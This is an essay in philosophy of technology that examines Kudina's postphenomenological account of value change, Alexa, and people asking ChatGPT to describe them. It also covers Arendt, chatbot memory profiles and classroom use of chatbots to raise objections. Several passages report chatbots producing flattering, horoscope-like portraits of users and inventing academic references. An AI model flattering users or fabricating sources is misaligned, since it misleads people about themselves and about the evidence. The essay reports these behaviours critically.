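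The reply is less successful at distinguishing a considered change of mind from mere adaptation. Dewey called values "the fruit of intelligently directed activity", so his account needs a way to tell when the activity was intelligent. Keira weighed Alexa's benefits against its risks and kept her speakers, while Gwyneth unplugged hers. Value dynamism describes both of them equally well. Kudina and Coeckelbergh seem to be criticising Keira's reasoning when they remark that it suits the company, but value dynamism provides no basis for that criticism.

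Van de Poel's sixteen conditions for a responsible social experiment could help here. For instance, the people in the experiment should know about it and be able to influence it and withdraw. Kudina reproduces the list in a note, mainly to argue that his approach also needs a way of looking ahead, but it would give her a standpoint for criticism. The children who asked Alexa for homework answers didn't know about the log, and Joanne's sister got a misleading account of who might be listening. A critic can object to how these children came to think about privacy without claiming to know what privacy must always mean. Technology might one day change people's views about consent too, but a critic needs only enough agreement about consent to make the judgment now.

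Kudina's practical advice would benefit from the same addition. She asks users to consider what a device's design encourages, what it makes harder, how it affects their dealings with others and whether any of their values conflict. For designers, she discusses Value Sensitive Design, a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed for building ethical values into technology from the start. It comes with a list of twelve values to consider, to which they later added courtesy. Kudina thinks the list is too close to a universal code and wants designers to find out what a value means to the people concerned.

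Kudina has a point, as the example of courtesy shows. An engineer who ticked it off the list might well produce an assistant that answers every insult politely. Keira thought this kind of politeness was wrong, and complained that when someone is mean to Alexa, it "won't fight it back". Designers could learn this from interviews like hers before the product went on sale. Kudina accepts that such studies take time and training and that designers would still face trade-offs. She leaves them to decide, case by case, whether the extra knowledge is worth the effort, which is a weak safeguard when they work for the company that keeps the recordings.

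## Chatbots and the question "who am I?"

When new owners ask "Alexa, who am I?", they want to hear a name. Kudina discusses the question only in the closing pages of the 2021 paper, where she writes that it "inevitably has a deeper meaning" and that the lemniscate helps to keep the answer open. Voice assistants of that time could tell members of a household apart but couldn't describe them, whereas ChatGPT may answer the same question with several paragraphs about the user's character, interests and habits of mind. The gap between voice assistants and chatbots narrowed in 2025, when Amazon launched Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on large language models.

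Kudina left it to later research whether the lemniscate could extend from individuals to social and political life, and how it would apply to systems that learn from users' behaviour and so give rise to new uses. In their 2026 chapter, Longo and Kudina answer the first question at length and touch on the second, using the case of people who ask ChatGPT to describe them.

### Portraits on request

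The request spread as a kind of game. Tom Morgan, a newsletter founder, suggested on X that people ask ChatGPT for one thing about themselves that they might not know, and VentureBeat's *The one question you need to ask ChatGPT right now* recommended it to a wider audience. *What ChatGPT Has Learned About Me* (Ambrogi, 2025) reported that OpenAI joined in in April 2025, when it had just extended ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and offered users a description of themselves as a teaser. Ambrogi, a legal journalist, got one that began "Part journalist, part lawyer, all insight". In *Describe me*, Manton (2025) borrowed the prompt from another blogger and got a portrait of a "deeply thoughtful, independent-minded developer and writer".

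Longo and Kudina collected similar cases from blogs, the press, Reddit and a few academic papers. They divide what people do with such portraits into four movements. In the first, affective appropriation, users arrive curious or hoping for recognition, and a fluent, approving reply makes them feel seen. The researcher Faith Jeremiah compared working with GPT-4 to confiding in someone who doesn't judge. Longo and Kudina say the technology stays "largely transparent" at this point, which is how Ihde described glasses. That seems wrong for someone reading a page of text about herself, although she may well forget how ChatGPT produced it.

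A portrait that doesn't fit causes friction. The blogger Adam Chandler found that his "sounded like me without being about me". Eric Hal Schwartz, who asked for an image of his life, had to tell ChatGPT that he was a writer, not a photographer, and felt that he was negotiating over his own portrait. Longo and Kudina think such mismatches help people grasp things about themselves that had been implicit. Chandler's reaction might lead to that, but Schwartz's correction doesn't necessarily, since he presumably already knew his occupation.

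People then share their portraits. In one Reddit thread, users posted ChatGPT's guesses about how others would describe them. One said that "empathetic, thoughtful, occasionally self-critical" was "basically everyone on Reddit", while another thought that ChatGPT knew them better than their boss did. In the last movement, sedimentation, users learn what to ask and what tone to expect, and the system changes through feedback and retraining. Longo and Kudina describe this movement only in general terms and give no case of it, and a few one-off posts could hardly provide one.

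The portraits apply the lemniscate to the question in the 2021 paper's title, which the paper's examples didn't cover. When a user asks Alexa for the news, the world side of the figure consists of events that happened without her. When she asks ChatGPT to describe her, much of the material comes from her own earlier messages. Amanda Smith, who tried Morgan's kind of prompt for the technology site CNET, concluded that ChatGPT could only "connect dots I had already placed". A user could still learn something this way, as people do when they reread an old diary. But unlike a diary, ChatGPT rewrites her words in a style that other people helped to form and OpenAI adjusted.

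### Politics without opening the black box

Longo and Kudina want to show that these exchanges are political, and they reject the common view of an AI algorithm as a "black box", whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they can't. On this view, the algorithm's politics are hidden in the code, the model and the training data, and it acts on people from outside. It seems to follow that users can't engage with it politically until someone reveals how it works.

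Longo and Kudina consider this a category mistake, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. Similarly, they argue, how an algorithm works is a different kind of question from what is at stake in its use. Published code may mean nothing to the public, and people can understand a good deal without it. Gig workers, for example, have found ways to game Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm.

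For a positive account they turn to Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), the German-born political theorist. Plato had treated the visible world of human affairs as a shadow of a truer one, and Arendt thought this turned politics into designing society to fit a model. For her, politics concerns what appears to people, who see it from different positions and have to judge it together. People need durable things such as records and artworks to do this, because deeds and words otherwise vanish. They also need one another, because judging something means imagining how it looks from where others stand. Arendt thought that who a person is also emerges among others, through speaking and acting in front of them rather than by looking inward.

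A ChatGPT portrait fits this account fairly well because it turns something private into a lasting text that other people can judge. Longo and Kudina's other example is Alfonso Santarpia's study of poetry sessions with ChatGPT. Participants used its verses to explore their feelings, and discussing the verses in a group let others respond to those feelings.

The Reddit thread supports Arendt more strongly than Longo and Kudina claim. People readily accept vague, flattering descriptions of themselves as accurate, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. In October 2024 the programmer Simon Willison found that even the few notes in his ChatGPT memory were enough to produce a "convincing pseudo-horoscope". Someone alone with such a portrait has no good way to tell whether it would suit a stranger equally well, but she finds out when she sees that strangers got nearly the same one. Here other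 people give her information about herself that introspection couldn't.

That doesn't necessarily make the thread political. People also compare horoscopes, and few would call that politics. Arendt drew a firm line between public affairs and private life, whereas Longo and Kudina hold that even the smallest exchange with a chatbot is "already saturated with publicity". If they are right, calling one exchange political doesn't distinguish it from any other. They are more persuasive in arguing that portraits help set the standards by which people judge each other's worth. They cite a report on students who have ChatGPT write their personal statements. If the people who read applications got used to such polished statements, they might mark down an applicant who wrote her own. She would then have a political complaint even if she had never used a chatbot.

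Longo and Kudina's argument about transparency also needs qualifying. *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces a profile that ChatGPT had built of one user. It listed his interest in database indexing, the months in which he had discussed it, his country, his device and his "average conversation depth", which was 2.5. The profile is duller than the portraits people post but probably more consequential, since ChatGPT can draw on it in later answers. Uber drivers can test a theory about surge pricing against the fares they are offered, but a ChatGPT user who argues with her portrait may not change the profile, and she can't contest an entry she has never seen. Longo and Kudina do want audits of models and data to continue, and they also ask policymakers to look beyond transparency by assessing how AI makes people visible to others and involving the public in design.

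They want designers to create "productive friction" through interfaces that help people revise and contest what a system produces, and that offer several versions instead of one comforting text. They don't say what such an interface would look like. A simple version would show a user two or three conflicting portraits of her, with the conversations each was based on, and ask which parts she disputed.

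### Does the portrait replace introspection?

Longo and Kudina partly dispute the work of scholars who think that algorithms are taking over self-understanding. Eran Fisher argued in a 2022 book, *Algorithms and Subjectivity*, that algorithmic knowledge is meant to bypass people's reflection and so weakens their capacity for self-criticism. Sibichan Joseph, in a 2025 paper on judgment at work, warned of a "collapse of introspection" as people delegate the work of knowing themselves to machines. Longo and Kudina reply that both treat users as largely passive. The users they describe correct their portraits, joke about them and post them for others to judge, so a chatbot gives them an occasion to interpret themselves rather than doing it for them.

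These cases refute only the claim that algorithms always displace reflection, so Fisher and Joseph could still be right about most users. Writing a blog post about one's portrait is already a kind of reflection, and users who read theirs, feel pleased and close the app leave no record. Chandler wasn't a typical reader either. The title of his post shows that he told ChatGPT to "play it straight", so he apparently already expected flattery.

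Even people who publish their reactions don't all report friction. In Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT to reveal my 'Shadow Persona'*, a writer who tests AI for a living called the result "uncomfortably accurate". In Scientific American's *Can a generative AI agent accurately mimic my personality*, a journalist compared meeting an AI agent modelled on an interview with them to looking into a funhouse mirror. A few articles can show that both reactions occur, but not how common either is. The studies by Jeremiah and Santarpia don't show this either, since Jeremiah studied her own experience and Santarpia studied a therapeutic setting.

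The portraits may also be getting harder to dismiss. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, a study led by Aidan Wright found that widely available models could predict participants' personality, key behaviours and daily emotions from their own words, at least as accurately as the people closest to the participants could. On this evidence, people can learn some true things about themselves from a model, although Longo and Kudina say that algorithms don't tell us who we are. If so, friction isn't always a sign of insight, because a user who rejects an unflattering but accurate description may be protecting herself from it.

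Fisher's worry, though, is about the portrait's influence, not its accuracy. To study that influence, researchers could give some people a portrait drawn from their own chats, others a generic portrait and others none, and ask all of them to describe themselves beforehand and again a month later. If people's self-descriptions moved towards the generic portrait as readily as towards their own, Fisher's side would have the stronger argument.

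### The charge of individualism

Critics of postphenomenology have long said that it looks at one person with one device and misses the society around them. Kaplan (2009), in *What things still don't do*, made a version of this charge against Verbeek's *What Things Do*. He praised Verbeek for explaining how technology helps to shape experience, but thought the book neglected the material conditions in which people produce things and failed to criticise the social and political context in which they design and use them. Andrew Feenberg, a critical theorist of technology, wanted postphenomenologists to study "humans–technology" relations, with "humans" in the plural.

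In 2024 Kristy Claassen, writing from within the school, replied that the human it describes had never been a solitary "I". Claassen drew on Alfred Schutz, a phenomenologist of social life, who held that people understand the world through a stock of knowledge they largely share with others. Claassen therefore argued that the familiar formula of I, technology and world should begin with "we". Claassen's dissertation, *Being Human* (2026), develops this interest in social selves by evaluating AI through Ubuntu, the southern African philosophy in which people become persons through other people.

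Longo and Kudina use Gadamer to make a similar reply. Each person's horizon combines her own past with an inherited tradition, so other people influence her understanding even when she is alone with ChatGPT. They also influence ChatGPT's answers, because developers trained it on what other people wrote. When she posts the result, she adds to the background against which the next person will read theirs. This answers both the charge of individualism and Kudina's question about whether the lemniscate extends beyond the individual.

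It does less to answer Kaplan, because a social account of the user still leaves out who built the system and what they gain from it. OpenAI decides what ChatGPT remembers and how warmly it writes, and in April 2025 it invited people to ask for portraits. Chandler published his post on 15 April and Manton followed a day later. In Longo and Kudina's terms, they were making a private encounter public. They were also giving a new product feature free publicity, which the four movements do not account for.

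Longo and Kudina say that language models tend to reproduce "neoliberal meritocracy" and a uniform idea of the self, which users can resist by correcting the models. The source they cite for this dates from 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Manton's portrait, which singles out an "entrepreneurial streak", supports the criticism only slightly, because Manton does run a business. To establish the criticism, someone would have to collect many portraits and check whether ChatGPT also describes nurses and retired people as entrepreneurial.

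### Does the chatbot itself interpret?

In Kudina's 2021 account, technology contributes to meaning, but only people make sense of anything. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren (2024), in *ChatGPT, Postphenomenology, and the Human-Technology-Reality Relations*, think chatbots go further. They call ChatGPT "a kind of hermeneutic agent" and contrast it with a thermometer. The thermometer's mercury expands, but only the person reading it interprets the change. ChatGPT must relate a prompt to other things before replying, and it adapts the reply to the user. They suspect it infers the user's gender, education and location from how she writes. On their view, she meets a world that ChatGPT has already interpreted.

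They don't claim that ChatGPT understands text as people do, and they present the argument as speculative. When they asked ChatGPT, its answer was that it has no true understanding, which is awkward for their argument. They reply that the answer proves little because its developers trained it to give such answers. This is fair, but an answer claiming understanding would prove equally little. Their main reason is that ChatGPT's output makes enough sense for everyday purposes. That shows that people can find meaning in the output, but they can also find meaning in a thermometer reading. ChatGPT differs from a thermometer in how flexibly it responds to context, and whether that amounts to interpretation depends on what else interpretation requires.

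Razeghi (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard, requires much more in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, reserving understanding for people who stand in a historical tradition and can answer for what they say. A model turns prompts and training text into "candidate readings", which guide action only once a person adopts them. Razeghi warns of interpretive misplacement, in which people treat a fluent reading as the settled meaning when they have no alternatives to compare it with and cannot trace it to its sources. Razeghi had law, education and public moral debate in mind, but the description also closely fits a ChatGPT portrait.

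The two sides are closer than their vocabularies suggest, since Hongladarom and van der Vaeren concede that ChatGPT lacks human understanding and Razeghi allows it "artificial interpretation". They differ more over responsibility. If ChatGPT describes someone as impatient in a portrait and she objects, it may apologise and write a gentler version, but it has no reputation or relationship to lose by being wrong. Razeghi's vocabulary makes that easier to remember. In her 2023 book, Kudina takes a position between the two, spreading moral agency across people and technologies without making technologies moral agents. On this view, a chatbot could affect what someone thinks of herself, and the people who built and deployed it could still be responsible for the effect.

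Even on Razeghi's stricter view, the lemniscate fits chatbots poorly, which bears on Kudina's question about systems that learn. The figure explains how a person accumulates prior judgments, but it shows the technology only as the point where the line crosses itself. ChatGPT also accumulates information from earlier chats. In May 2025 Willison complained that its new memory had taken away his control over what it recorded. He didn't want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect his work, and when he tested how well a model could guess where a photograph was taken, he realised that it could get his location from earlier chats. Longo and Kudina write that user and system "co-evolve", but they reprint the 2023 figure unchanged. To show this, the figure would need a return path to the technology as well as to the person. It would also have to separate memory, which changes how ChatGPT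 responds to one user, from retraining, which can change it for everyone.

### Practising against objections

Students can ask a chatbot to attack their arguments instead of asking it to describe their characters. Kudina, Ballsun-Stanton and Alfano (2025), in *The use of large language models as scaffolds for proleptic reasoning*, recommend this as practice in anticipating and answering objections, which is what "proleptic" means here. Ballsun-Stanton tells students to think of ChatGPT as a drunk tutor, who always sounds authoritative and is usually right. Because they can't rely on it, they have to check each objection, and they learn from checking even the bad ones.

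In Kudina's classes at Delft and Yale, students prepared for a debate on whether governments should use AI to help allocate social benefits. Her sample prompt was for two arguments and three counterarguments, with academic references. The students reworked the results, anticipated what their classmates would say and found that many of the references didn't exist. In Ballsun-Stanton's classes at Macquarie University in Sydney, some students tried out ideas on a chatbot first because they were afraid of looking bad in front of the others.

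This is much like productive friction, with the advantage that a teacher can require it. Kudina and colleagues base their case on scaffolding, the idea from developmental psychology that outside support helps people learn a skill, rather than on the lemniscate. They mention an "appropriation process" in passing when discussing the metaphors people use to make sense of chatbots. The lemniscate would have suited the subject, since a student who meets a good objection has to revise an earlier judgment and brings the revised one to the next debate.

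They call their classroom examples "non-conclusive" and ask for formal evaluation. They also report a less encouraging example from a colleague's critical thinking class, where many of the low-effort assignments had exactly the same argument structure, with the same flaws. The students had given the free version of ChatGPT nearly the same prompt and handed in its output.
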